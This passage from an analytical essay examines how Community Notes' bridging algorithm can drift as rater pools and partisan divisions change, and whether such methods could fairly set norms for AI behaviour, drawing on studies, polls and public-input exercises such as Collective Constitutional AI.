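Deleting people is also a poor model of slow drift because it removes the busiest raters of five years all at once. Real raters leave at different times, and others may rate the notes they would have rated. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't allow for such adaptation. Their yearly figures are more useful for tracking drift. The Gini coefficient for ratings per person was 0.69 in 2021, 0.78 in 2022, 0.81 in 2023, and 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025. They conclude that activity has become more concentrated in a shrinking core of raters, but the coefficient hasn't risen since 2023.

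### The politics of the busiest raters

Losing the busiest raters would mostly reduce the number of ratings, unless those raters differ from everyone else. To find out how they differ, Nudo and colleagues examined 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts whose authors earlier research had classified as Democrats or Republicans.

Active raters keep returning to notes on the same accounts. According to the team's fitted curve, someone who has given 1,000 ratings has rated notes on posts by about 340 different authors. When the team shuffled the post authors at random among the ratings, the figure was about 590. Notes on closely watched accounts may therefore depend on the same few raters.

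To measure political leaning, the team scored each rating as +1 or −1. Approving a critical note on a Democrat's post or rejecting one on a Republican's post counts as +1, and the opposite ratings count as −1. The signs are reversed for notes that defend a post. A rater's leaning is the average of these scores, from −1 for a consistently Democratic pattern to +1 for a consistently Republican one. The team calculated it only for people with at least 30 ratings.

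The average leaning of all these raters was −0.08, close to balance. But the most active tenth leaned Republican and split more clearly into two camps than any other tenth for which the paper gives a figure. The team measured the split with Ashman's D, which compares the distance between two peaks in a distribution with their width. Values above 2 indicate separate groups. D was 2.80 for the least active tenth and 4.17 for the most active.

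This is useful evidence because it relies on the politics of post authors instead of the learned axis. But part of the difference in D would appear even if active people were no more partisan, because averaging more ratings reduces chance variation and so narrows both humps.

Partisanship and good judgment can also produce the same score. Someone who rates only accurate notes on Republicans' posts and approves them all gets −1. This could affect many people, since raters are so selective about whose posts they follow. But it doesn't easily explain why the busiest raters lean Republican. Republicans' posts receive more notes, so approving everything would tend to push a rater's score the other way.

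If the busiest raters do lean to one side, deleting them both reduces the number of ratings and changes the political balance of the pool, so the rerun combines the two effects.

### When a note becomes visible

The group of people rating a note can change within minutes. Once the note appears under its post, contributors who would never have looked for it see it while browsing.

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Yuwei Chuai, Gabriele Lenzini and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings from 583,285 people, covering late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of these notes, and 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status.

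The notes that disappeared had received more ratings on average (201) than those that stayed (175), so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the losses. The subject of the post mattered more. Notes on political posts had 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts. The odds were 17% higher for notes on health posts and 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

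To measure the effect of a note becoming visible, the team counted ratings in 15-minute intervals, from four hours before display to four hours after. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and checks whether the numbers jump away from it when the event happens. The model allows each note its own baseline, so permanent differences between notes can't produce the jump.

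The team also measured how similar each rater was to the note's author, using the 200 numbers that their model gives each person based on past ratings. Pairs of people who gave a note the same verdict had an average similarity of 0.136, and pairs who gave it opposite verdicts averaged −0.097. The team called a rater similar to the author if their similarity was above 0.136 and dissimilar if it was below −0.097. Similar raters gave 26.5% of the ratings in the eight hours around display, dissimilar raters gave 7.9%, and raters in between gave the rest.

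The table shows the jump at display. Net helpful ratings are helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones, per note and 15-minute interval.

| Change at display | All displayed notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | +39.3% | +17.3% | +89.5% |
| Net helpful ratings, all raters | +0.255 | +0.154 | +0.503 |
| Net helpful ratings, similar raters | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
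| Net helpful ratings, dissimilar raters | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Most of the extra ratings were favourable, even for notes that later disappeared. If these jumps lasted for the whole four hours, such a note would lose one or two net helpful ratings among dissimilar raters and gain about nine from everyone else. These changes would make the note safer in a simple vote, but in a bridging system further support from the author's side adds little, while a few rejections from the other side can lower the intercept a lot.

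This is self-selection at the level of a single note. A note's raters can change even if nobody joins or leaves Community Notes, because visibility affects who sees the note and who feels strongly enough to respond. The numbers are small, with dissimilar raters giving only about 2.5 ratings per note in the eight hours. The net figures also don't show whether more dissimilar raters arrived after the note was displayed or whether those who arrived were harsher.

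The timing of display could explain part of the drop in approval among raters who usually disagree with a note's author. X displays a note once its score passes the threshold, often because a few of these raters have just found it helpful. Approval from this group is then unusually high just before display, and it would return to normal afterwards even if visibility had no effect. The drop should be largest for notes that passed by luck, which are also the most likely to disappear. An interrupted time series can't rule this out, because display depends on the same ratings it is supposed to change. Luck is less likely to explain the large jump in the number of ratings.

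### What the rerun without opponents adds

Chuai and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the ratings that similar and dissimilar raters gave after the notes were displayed. The helpfulness scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially, while those of the stable notes fell slightly. When the team removed only the dissimilar raters' ratings, scores rose for both groups of notes, and rose more for those that had disappeared.

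These results support the idea that ratings from opponents pushed notes below the threshold. But the paper reports the changes in scores and not the resulting statuses, so we don't know how many of the 13,202 notes would have stayed visible. Some increase is also automatic, because deleting the most critical group of ratings would raise almost any note's score. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of unhelpful ratings from people in the other groups.

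The definition of a dissimilar rater is also a problem. The team fitted the 200-number model without penalties to nearly all the ratings, including those made after display, so a person's rejection of a note could help classify that person as dissimilar to its author. Using only ratings from before display would avoid this.

This rerun mainly affects intercepts. Similar and dissimilar raters together gave about 1.4% of the 35 million ratings in the eight hours around display, so the deletion probably hardly moved the axis. For the same reason, the rerun can't show what would happen if the axis drifted over several years. The paper gives one disappearance rate for the whole period. A rate for each quarter would show whether verdicts had become less stable as the pool changed.

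### Raters who stay away

People can also affect a verdict by not rating. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compares notes on easy-to-check claims with notes on hard-to-check ones. Contributors proposed notes on both equally often. But for each additional point on the study's difficulty score, a note received 6.5 fewer ratings, including 5.1 fewer "helpful" ratings. The number of "unhelpful" ratings fell by only 1.3, which could be due to chance.

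The paper attributes this to raters avoiding difficult claims rather than rating them and disagreeing. The notes may be part of the reason, since raters more often marked notes on difficult claims as missing key points. That would make some people less willing to call these notes helpful, even if they had made the effort to evaluate them.

This kind of avoidance lowers the number of ratings even if the axis doesn't change. So if the news moved towards subjects that are harder to check, X might publish fewer notes even if the raters and their disagreements stayed the same. But the comparison is between claims, so it doesn't show whether this has happened over time.

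### Simulated raters with known opinions

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates both raters and notes, because with real data nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to be published. Each simulated note has a true helpfulness and position on one axis, and each rater has a true leniency and position on the same axis. The simulation combines these numbers as in X's formula, adds some randomness, and produces a rating of helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

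The team chose the settings so that the three answers were about as common as on X. They also copied the real distribution of ratings, in which many notes and raters have only a few. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings. In the tests described here, every simulated rater was honest.

The algorithm did well in a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. It missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With ratings as sparse as on X, it missed at least about 40% of the helpful notes in every scenario, and over 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

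The algorithm's errors also depended on which notes the raters chose to rate. When raters mostly rated notes from their own side, the algorithm missed more helpful notes, and a larger share of the notes it published were unhelpful. Both errors became less common when raters mostly rated notes from the other side. The reason is the same as for the note that only Ann and Ben rated.

The most alarming result is that almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful when the notes divided strongly into two camps. But part of this may come from the scale of the factors. Truong and colleagues count a note as unhelpful if its true factor is beyond 0.5 in either direction, however high its helpfulness, and X's rule applies the same limit to the fitted factor. The fitted scale is arbitrary, as shown earlier. If notes have true factors near 1 or −1 and raters' factors are typically 0.25 from zero, the penalties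 would shrink the note factors to about 0.4 and stretch the rater factors to compensate. Many polarised notes would then fall within X's limit even though their true factors exceed it.

That would still be a problem for X, but it would mean that the algorithm correctly identified which notes were polarised and only incorrectly estimated how polarised they were.

The errors were also often small. In the scenario with no polarisation and no preference for one side's notes, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication, so many of the wrongly published notes must have been close to the threshold.

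These simulations can't show the effects of axis drift. Each is a single snapshot with one disagreement between two equally large sides, and the model has one axis to represent that disagreement. The errors therefore come from the intercepts, the scale and the shortage of ratings. Truong and colleagues describe their setup as the most basic test the algorithm should be able to pass. A second disagreement or sides of unequal size would make the task harder.

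### Error or correction

When a note loses its helpful status, the later verdict may be a mistake, or it may correct an earlier one. One reason to see it as a correction is that a note only has to pass the threshold once to become visible, so some mediocre notes will pass briefly by luck. A rolling consensus is supposed to remove their helpful status later. Another reason is that the later verdict uses more ratings, including some from opponents who hadn't seen the note before. If they reject it, the early ratings didn't reflect real agreement between the two sides.

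*Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (2025) gives a condition under which running ratings correct themselves in this way. When people see an item's average rating before giving their own, early errors wear off as more people rate, provided that easily influenced people don't have different private opinions from everyone else.

Suppose half the raters privately give an item 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so the true average is 0.5. If everyone shifts their rating halfway towards the average they see, that average settles at 0.5, even if the early ratings happen to be high. If only the critics shift halfway and the enthusiasts don't shift at all, the average settles at 0.63, and further ratings won't correct it.

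Community Notes probably doesn't meet this condition. In Chuai and colleagues' data, people close to the author became more favourable after display, and people far from the author became less so. Display also changes who rates, while the paper's model concerns only how people rate. More ratings improve the verdict only if the additional raters represent the contributors at least as well as the earlier ones did.

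Chuai and colleagues believe that most disappearances reflect ideology more than poor quality. Their best evidence comes from the sources that notes cite. After a note was displayed, similar raters became more favourable to it by almost the same amount whether its sources were low-quality (0.155) or high-quality (0.161). Dissimilar raters turned against notes citing high-quality sources and notes citing left-leaning or neutral outlets, but showed no clear change towards notes citing right-leaning ones. If raters were judging accuracy, better sources should have made more difference.

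That is a reasonable argument, but a note's writer can misread an excellent source or rebut a claim that the post never made. The team also points out that most ratings after display are favourable, but this is weak evidence in a bridging system. They cite research showing that the algorithm selects accurate notes, but the same algorithm also produced the later verdict, with more ratings.

Professional fact-checkers could help settle the question by judging random samples of the notes that disappeared and the notes that stayed, without knowing which were which. If both groups were equally accurate, users would be losing good information when notes disappeared. Even then, X's algorithm might have followed its own rule correctly, since that rule doesn't test accuracy.

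The reruns without the busiest raters are ambiguous for the same reason. Nudo and colleagues compare each result with the verdicts from the full pool, but those verdicts aren't necessarily right. Without a few very active partisans, a note might get the approval it deserves, or it might appear to have cross-party support only because the people who would have objected were removed.

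## Disagreements about AI that do not follow party lines

Suppose a company used bridging to decide how its AI systems should behave. Raters would judge proposed norms, such as "a chatbot may act as a companion to a lonely adult", and the company would adopt those with support on both sides of the learned axis. If that axis mainly reflected party, as it does among Americans on Community Notes, the method would guard against one-sided norms only on questions that divide people by party.

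Opinion polls can help show which disagreements about AI follow party lines. Pollsters ask respondents about their party, age and gender, so they don't have to infer who disagrees with whom. But most poll questions are about AI in general or its regulation, and only a few touch on how an AI system should treat its users.

### Party gaps and other gaps

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a February survey of 5,119 American adults. Of these, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected both equally. In the detailed tables that Pew Research Center (2026) published with the report, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected a negative effect. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

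The gap between women (43%) and men (36%) was about as wide as the gap between the parties. The gap between adults under 30 (48%) and those aged 65 or over (35%) was about twice as wide. The widest gap was between White adults (43%) and English-speaking Asian adults (24%). Asian adults were still more hopeful after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education.

Three polls from October 2026 allow similar comparisons. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The table shows the gap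 in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans, and between the highest and lowest groups on the other characteristics. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Answer | Party | Gender | Age | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect society negatively (Pew, February) | 6 | 7 | 13 | – |
| AI is bad for society (ABC, October) | 16 | – | 12 | – |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator, October) | 12 | 11 | – | 32 |
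| Government does too little to regulate AI (USC, October) | 18 | – | 5 | 11 |

Views on regulation differ most by party, but anxiety about AI differs much more by how often people use it than by party. In Navigator's poll, 58% of people who seldom or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26% of frequent users. Small differences between the columns mean little, because chance alone tends to produce a larger gap between the highest and lowest of several groups than between two groups.

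Use of AI doesn't follow party closely. In Pew's February data, 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that Democrats used AI somewhat more at work, with 27.8% using it weekly or daily at the end of 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Democrats use AI at least as much as Republicans but worry about it more, while frequent users worry less than other people. An axis that represented party would therefore miss most of the division between users and non-users.

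Age is a less stable division. Younger people were more pessimistic in the Pew and ABC polls, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar result from Bentley University and Gallup. Nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. But in an earlier survey, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, younger Americans generally viewed AI more favourably than older ones, and men under 55 were especially positive (63% favourable). These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a person can like AI and still expect it to harm society.

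The evidence on religion is thin. In a Fox News poll, 52% of Catholic voters viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters and 53% of Republicans. Data on one denomination can't show how religious and secular people differ, and Catholics may also differ from other voters in age or income.

All these gaps are small compared with the 57 points that separated Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of notes by Democrats in the Birdwatch pilot. If the two parties are the same size, that gap accounts for about 33% of the variation in ratings. This share is the square of half the gap, divided by p × (1 − p), where p is the average of the two parties' proportions. The same formula gives 0.4% for Pew's question about society, 1.5% for Navigator's about anxiety and 4.6% for USC's about regulation. It gives 10.5% for AI use in Navigator's poll, which is too high for the whole population because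 the comparison leaves out moderate users.

Someone's party is a weak predictor of what they think of AI, and their age and gender are not much better. A bridging algorithm could still learn a strong axis of disagreement, because matrix factorization can pick up any pattern that runs through many ratings, including combinations of attitudes for which pollsters have no category.

### Regulation and trust

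Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, though the Democratic majority is larger. In the USC survey, 86% of Democrats, 72% of independents and others, and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Navigator's poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Independents, at 56%, were below both parties rather than between them.

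A party-based bridging system would probably find support on both sides for a general statement that governments should regulate AI more, but agreement on the details is less certain. When Navigator Research let people choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation.

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, according to a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) also said that AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles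 Times, 2026) adds that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of development than people aged 60 or older.

The relationship between trust in institutions and party can reverse, so trust isn't a fixed alternative to party. Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 how confident people were that the US government would regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Assuming the parties are equally large, the correlation between being a Democrat and lacking this confidence went from −0.16 to +0.14. Control of the White House changed between the two surveys, which may explain much of the reversal.

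Trust in companies has also become partisan. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats.

Andreou and Sirivianos found a second axis of disagreement in Community Notes, and they interpret it as institutional trust. If they are right, the axis's relationship with party could change when a new government takes office, because a rater might distrust an official statement under one president and believe the same statement under another.

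In the USC survey, distrust of big technology companies was a key predictor of wanting regulation. But 71% of respondents, including most Republicans and most daily AI users, said they did not trust these companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres. If a rater pool had the same balance, the trusting minority would be too small to shift the learned axis much.

### Whether the party gap has widened

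Pew has asked one question every year since 2021, which makes it the best measure of change. Pew asks whether people are more excited than concerned about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table shows the share who were more concerned. The party figures come from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the age figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

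| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 55% | 59% |

The party gap closed by 2025 and then reopened in the opposite direction. It grew from one point in June 2025 to seven in June 2026, half its size in 2021. Sampling error alone could change the gap by about five points between two surveys of this size, so the increase is probably real but its exact size is uncertain. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults shrank from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026.

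Most of the party shift came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates' views in both parties didn't change significantly. The busiest Community Notes raters are more divided than the rest, so if similarly divided raters also dominated a system for AI norms, its ratings could be more partisan than these polls suggest.

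The partisan gap has widened since 2024 on other measures. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap two years earlier.

It's harder to tell whether the gap widened during 2026, because none of these polls gives party figures for the same question at two dates in the year. Pew's February question about society and ABC's October question look similar, but Pew offered a middle answer, while ABC's results divide almost everyone between good and bad. Among people who chose a side in Pew's survey, 75% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans expected a negative effect, a gap of about nine points, compared with 16 in October. The gap may have widened, or the different wording may have produced the increase.

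These reversals would create errors in a model that weights old and new ratings equally. Republicans are seven points more concerned about AI than Democrats on average across Pew's six surveys, but Democrats are seven points more concerned in the latest one. A bridging system with a six-year record of opinions like these could place a new rater who is concerned about AI closer to Republicans, even though that person is now more likely to be a Democrat.

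### Views on how AI should behave

Someone can want strict regulation of AI companies and also want a chatbot that never refuses a request. The figures above don't cover norms of conduct, including when a chatbot should refuse, how far it should defer to its user, whether it should act as a companion, and whether people owe it any moral consideration.

Pew's February survey comes closest on companionship, but it measured use rather than approval. A person might turn to a chatbot for comfort and still think companies shouldn't design it for that purpose. The survey found that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. One in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support, about twice the share of those aged 30 to 49. Women did so slightly more often than men, but men and women used chatbots for companionship equally often.

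The ABC poll included a question about a risk related to deference, and 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The share was 68% among Democrats, 63% among independents and 55% among Republicans, and it was 67% among adults under 50. Someone who fears this might want chatbots to encourage users to think for themselves, or might just want fewer people to use them.

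The parties agree most clearly in the AP-NORC poll on human control of AI, which about eight in ten adults call extremely or very important. But "human control" doesn't specify which humans should have it. A chatbot that always obeys its user and one that lets its developer overrule the user are both under human control. People who agree that human control is important could therefore disagree strongly about whose instructions a chatbot should follow.

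### How Polis finds its groups

Public-input exercises ask people about AI behaviour more directly. One of the best known used the consultation tool Polis, which finds its clusters of participants as follows:

1. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass.
2. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a map with two axes, on which people who vote alike are close together.
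3. It divides the people on the map into clusters, tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the number that separates them best.
4. It scores each statement by multiplying the shares of each cluster that agree with it, with a small correction for clusters with few votes.

If there are two clusters, and 90% of one and 80% of the other support a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If only 10% of the second cluster support it, the score is 0.09. Cluster size doesn't affect the score, so a small cluster can block a statement. This protects minorities that the software has identified as clusters.

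Polis, like Community Notes, learns its groups from whoever votes. Suppose 68 of 80 participants use chatbots, and 90% of users and 10% of non-users agree with a statement about companionship. If the clusters separate users from non-users, the statement's score is 0.09. If instead the other statements are mostly partisan and the clusters follow party, 78% of each cluster agree, and the same votes give a score of 0.61.

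Polis can represent more divisions than the base model of Community Notes because it uses two axes and can form more than two clusters. But it can't form a cluster from people who never take part, and a division that affects only a few statements may not show up on its map.

### Three public-input exercises

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis for *Collective Constitutional AI*, which aimed to write a constitution (a list of principles for training a chatbot). They recruited about 1,000 American adults to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography. The participants contributed over 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

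Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. Some of the statements they disagreed on resemble ordinary American political disputes, such as whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty. This suggests some overlap with party, but the exercise didn't measure that overlap, because the groups came from votes about AI and the organisers didn't select participants by party. The result also dates from 2023, when Republicans were still 13 points more concerned about AI than Democrats, so the same exercise might produce different groups today.

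In OpenAI's collective alignment work, published in 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their choices with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and revised parts of the document where the two conflicted. The exercise mainly compared participants with the document, so it didn't depend on dividing people into camps and provides no groups to match with political parties.

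The third exercise is a Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three answers differed in values, and the fourth was a Meta model's default answer.

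In one of the paper's examples, a user says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws comfort from the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one about how healing takes time. Both answers can be kind and accurate, so the disagreement is about how the AI should behave.

The team chose its main dimensions of disagreement in advance, based on earlier World Values Survey research. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones, and the other contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security. In every country, most people's choices were near the middle of both dimensions, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. People differed so much within each country that knowing someone's country isn't enough to predict which answers they prefer.

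Zhang and colleagues note that these dimensions correlate with common political divides. They balanced the samples on age, gender, education, region and, in the United States, race, but not on party. Because they set the dimensions in advance, the survey can't show whether the choices alone would have revealed other opinion groups.

The study also found that the 21 language models tested almost always gave secular and self-expressive answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. This problem would affect any learned axis. When a model generated four separate answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. When the team instead asked for four answers with diverse values in a single request, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

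Raters can't reveal a disagreement if they never see the options that divide them. If all four answers are secular, religious and secular raters may pick the same one only because they find it the least bad. Even a perfectly representative rater pool could then miss the division. Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with participants balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

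### Why Community Notes about AI don't settle the matter

Andreou and Sirivianos counted 42,665 notes under AI and technology. These notes divide the political camps less than most notes do, and X had published 21.7% of them, twice the rate for all notes. These figures don't necessarily show that people agree about AI across party lines.

But the study found these notes by matching keywords in their text, so they could include a note saying that AI generated a photograph of a flood or one correcting a false claim about a new chatbot. Raters judge whether a note helps readers understand a post. They can all agree that a picture is fake and still disagree about whether an AI system should have made it.

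Even if all 42,665 notes concerned norms, they would have little influence on the direction of the axis because they make up just 1.8% of the notes in the fit.

### A norm on companionship

*Collective Constitutional AI* used Polis clusters, OpenAI used rankings, and the Community Alignment team chose its dimensions in advance. None of them used the Community Notes model to decide how an AI system should behave. The risk that a bridging axis would overlook disagreements about AI norms is therefore inferred from Community Notes, and no one has observed this failure in a deployed system.

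The toy pool can show how large the effect might be if chatbot users and non-users disagree about the norm that a chatbot may act as a companion to a lonely adult. In Pew's data, about half of each party uses chatbots. The toy pool matches this split almost exactly, with 20 of its 80 raters in each combination of party and use.

No poll above measures approval of this norm. Suppose users and non-users differ on it as much as they differed on anxiety in Navigator's survey, so that 74% of users and 42% of non-users approve. If half the raters are users, 58% of the pool approves. Approval rises to 69% if 85% of the raters are users, and to 74% if all of them are. The assumed figures are the same in both parties, so a bridging algorithm with a party-based axis would treat each result as cross-party agreement.

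The increase is much smaller than in the original toy pool, where the average rating rose from 0.50 to 0.78 because the camps were almost completely opposed. When the camps differ by about as much as they do in the polls, an unbalanced pool is more likely to push a borderline norm above a threshold than to make a deeply unpopular one look like a consensus.

If a company collected ratings inside its own chatbot, the rater pool would include only people who use it. People who dislike how chatbots behave and therefore avoid them would have no influence, and refitting the model with more axes couldn't recover their views.

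A system for AI norms could learn its axis from ratings of the norms themselves instead of inheriting one from Community Notes. If use of AI divided people most, that would become the axis, but a minority of strongly partisan norms could still make it party. Suppose each of 100 norms divides people either by party, with a gap of 50 percentage points (roughly what the pilot showed), or by use of AI, with a gap of 32. In a balanced pool, party becomes the axis once 30 of the norms are partisan. If 85% of raters use AI, 18 are enough, because the shortage of non-users makes the division by use harder to detect.

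## Ways to keep the axis and the pool current

A company that used bridging for AI norms could try to avoid these errors by changing the model, recruiting different raters or giving old ratings less weight. X uses some of these methods for Community Notes. Researchers have tested a few others on past ratings, and the rest are only proposals.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More axes | New topics and alliances | Prediction tested on past data, publication rule only proposed |
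| Separate models by region, language and topic | New topics and regions | In use on X |
| Randomly sampled raters | Raters who choose what they rate | In use on X |
| Weighting raters by quality sensitivity | Careless or coordinated raters | Tested on past data |
| Panels, demographic weights, fixed items | Pool drift, and comparison over time | Proposed for bridging |
| Time windows or decay | Axis drift that old ratings hide | Proposed |
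| Drift monitoring | Detects both kinds of drift | Parts tested on past data |

### More axes

With a second axis, the model can record a division that it now misses. X would then need a rule for deciding which notes to publish based on both axes.

In the toy pool, where 85% of raters trust official bodies, a note that quotes a health agency gets 0.9 from trusting raters and 0.1 from sceptics, so it averages 0.78 in both parties. If a side approves any note with an average rating of at least 0.6, a rule that considers only party publishes this note. A rule that requires agreement on at least one axis also publishes it, because both parties approve. A rule that requires agreement on every axis does not publish it, because the sceptics reject it.

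The any-axis rule can't remove a false consensus, since it publishes every note the party rule would publish and more. The every-axis rule is safer, but fewer notes would appear because any one recorded division could block a note.

An every-axis rule would also give results that depend on how the map is rotated, even though rotation leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose X applied its present limit of 0.5 to both factors. A note with factors of 0.4 and 0.4 would pass, but rotating the map by 45 degrees would turn them into 0.57 and 0, and the note would fail. Limiting the note's distance from the centre of the map would avoid this, because rotation doesn't change that distance.

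The extra axis would help a little even without a new rule. In the toy pool, the unequal penalties would pull the zero point on the trust axis towards the halfway position, as they do for party, and the intercept of the popular trust notes would fall from 0.28 to about 0.16.

The main objection to adding factors is that the data are too thin. Goyal and colleagues point out that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so additional factors may fit noise and make every estimate less certain. They also note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in congressional votes. But party polarisation can make a legislature look one-dimensional, and the second axis in the Community Notes data improved predictions of unseen ratings, which an axis fitted to noise would not do.

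That reply works for the data as a whole but less well for single notes. The typical note has 37 ratings. If 15% of raters are sceptics, only five or six of those ratings come from sceptics, and fewer than three from the sceptics in each party. Many notes would need much more time to collect enough ratings for an every-axis rule.

### Separate models for regions, languages and topics

X runs many models with one axis each. The models share the same logic and settings but use different slices of the ratings, according to *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to Community Notes' public documentation. The Core model handles notes rated mostly by people in countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States. Expansion models add countries where the programme started more recently. Group models score a note only if at least 80% of its ratings come from one group of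 raters.

Fitting a model mainly to one country's ratings makes that country's axis less dependent on American politics. For example, a model fitted mainly to Japanese ratings would change little if Japanese raters lost interest in American notes.

Topic models are the closest thing X has to a remedy for a missing division. Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) describes how they work:

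1. X defines each topic by a short list of seed terms, such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo".
2. If a note on a post contains a seed term, the post and all its notes go into that topic. A classifier trained on these posts then looks for others that belong there.
3. X fits a separate one-axis model to the notes in each topic.
4. If that model gives a note an intercept below 0.25 or a factor beyond 0.5 in either direction, the note can't get helpful status.

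Football fans who disagree about Messi may come from both ends of the political axis. In a model of football notes alone, their rivalry can become the axis. Similarly, if the 20 trust notes in the toy pool have their own model, trust becomes the axis at once, whereas in the shared model this would take at least 81 trust notes in a balanced pool. Even with 85% trusting raters, the popular trust notes would have an intercept of about 0.16 and a factor of about 0.79, and would fail both of X's tests if the toy scores were on X's scale.

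X also fits the topic models without its usual filter for helpful raters, because the filter would remove too many ratings from these smaller datasets. As a side effect, raters who dissent on a topic stay in the calculation.

However, the topic models can only withhold notes, so they can't get a deserving note published. They also need at least five raters on each side of the topic's own axis before they can change a note's status. If 95% of a pool of 80 raters are trusting, only four are sceptics, so the protection would fail where the false consensus is strongest. Community Notes (2025) reports a change dated 17 March that gives a note more time to gather ratings if it otherwise qualifies but its topic model has too few. This helps if the missing raters exist and are just slow to arrive.

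The larger problem is that X chooses the topics in advance. Notes about a new division stay in the general models until someone notices the division and adds seed terms for it. Still, adding a topic is much quicker than waiting for years of old ratings to lose their influence. X reports that some topics are "better represented with narrower modeling" but gives no figures in the guide. Each topic model also has only one axis, so if a topic has two important divisions, a single axis still has to represent both.

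### Asking raters chosen at random

People usually choose which notes they rate, so a note's raters can be one-sided even if the whole pool is balanced. X tries to spread ratings more widely with a tab of ten posts whose notes need more ratings. According to Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, the aim is to make it more likely that people with diverse perspectives rate each note. But contributors still decide whether to open the tab and which notes to rate.

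Community Notes announced a check for notes that are about to be rated helpful but score significantly lower among randomly sampled raters. X introduced it as a defence against manipulation, but it should also help when raters choose which notes to rate with no intent to manipulate the result. If a campaign brings hundreds of enthusiasts to one note, the random sample shouldn't change much.

The check reportedly uses a second fit on the sampled ratings. It withholds a note if the sampled intercept is no higher than 0.30 and at least 0.15 below the ordinary intercept. The note must also have at least eight sampled ratings, including two from each side. For example, a note with an ordinary intercept of 0.42 and a sampled intercept of 0.25 would stay hidden, but one with intercepts of 0.50 and 0.34 would appear because 0.34 is above the 0.30 limit.

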